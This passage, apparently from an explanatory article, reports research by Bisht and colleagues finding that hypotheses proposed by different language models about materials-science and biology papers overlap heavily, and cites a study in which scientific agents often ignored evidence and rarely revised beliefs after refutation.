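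To test how varied the models' ideas are, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies the text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses per paper. For the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, where 1 means the same meaning, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6, so asking more models is a poor way to get more distinct questions.

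The figures cover only models, so they don't show whether a dozen scientists who had just read the same paper would do better. Bisht and colleagues suspect that the problem comes partly from the stage of training in which models learn to give answers that human raters like. If so, a predictor without that training might generate more varied questions, though it would still have learned from the same published papers.

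A system that ignores results also gains little from choosing good experiments. Bisht and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and others of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of runs, and changed their beliefs in response to a refutation in only 26 per cent of cases.

In ARIA's tests, people also decided what Albert should find out. The same is true of some well-known successes of AI in science. Bisht and colleagues point out that human researchers specified the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success when AI systems proposed a drug for an eye disease and generated millions of possible crystal structures.
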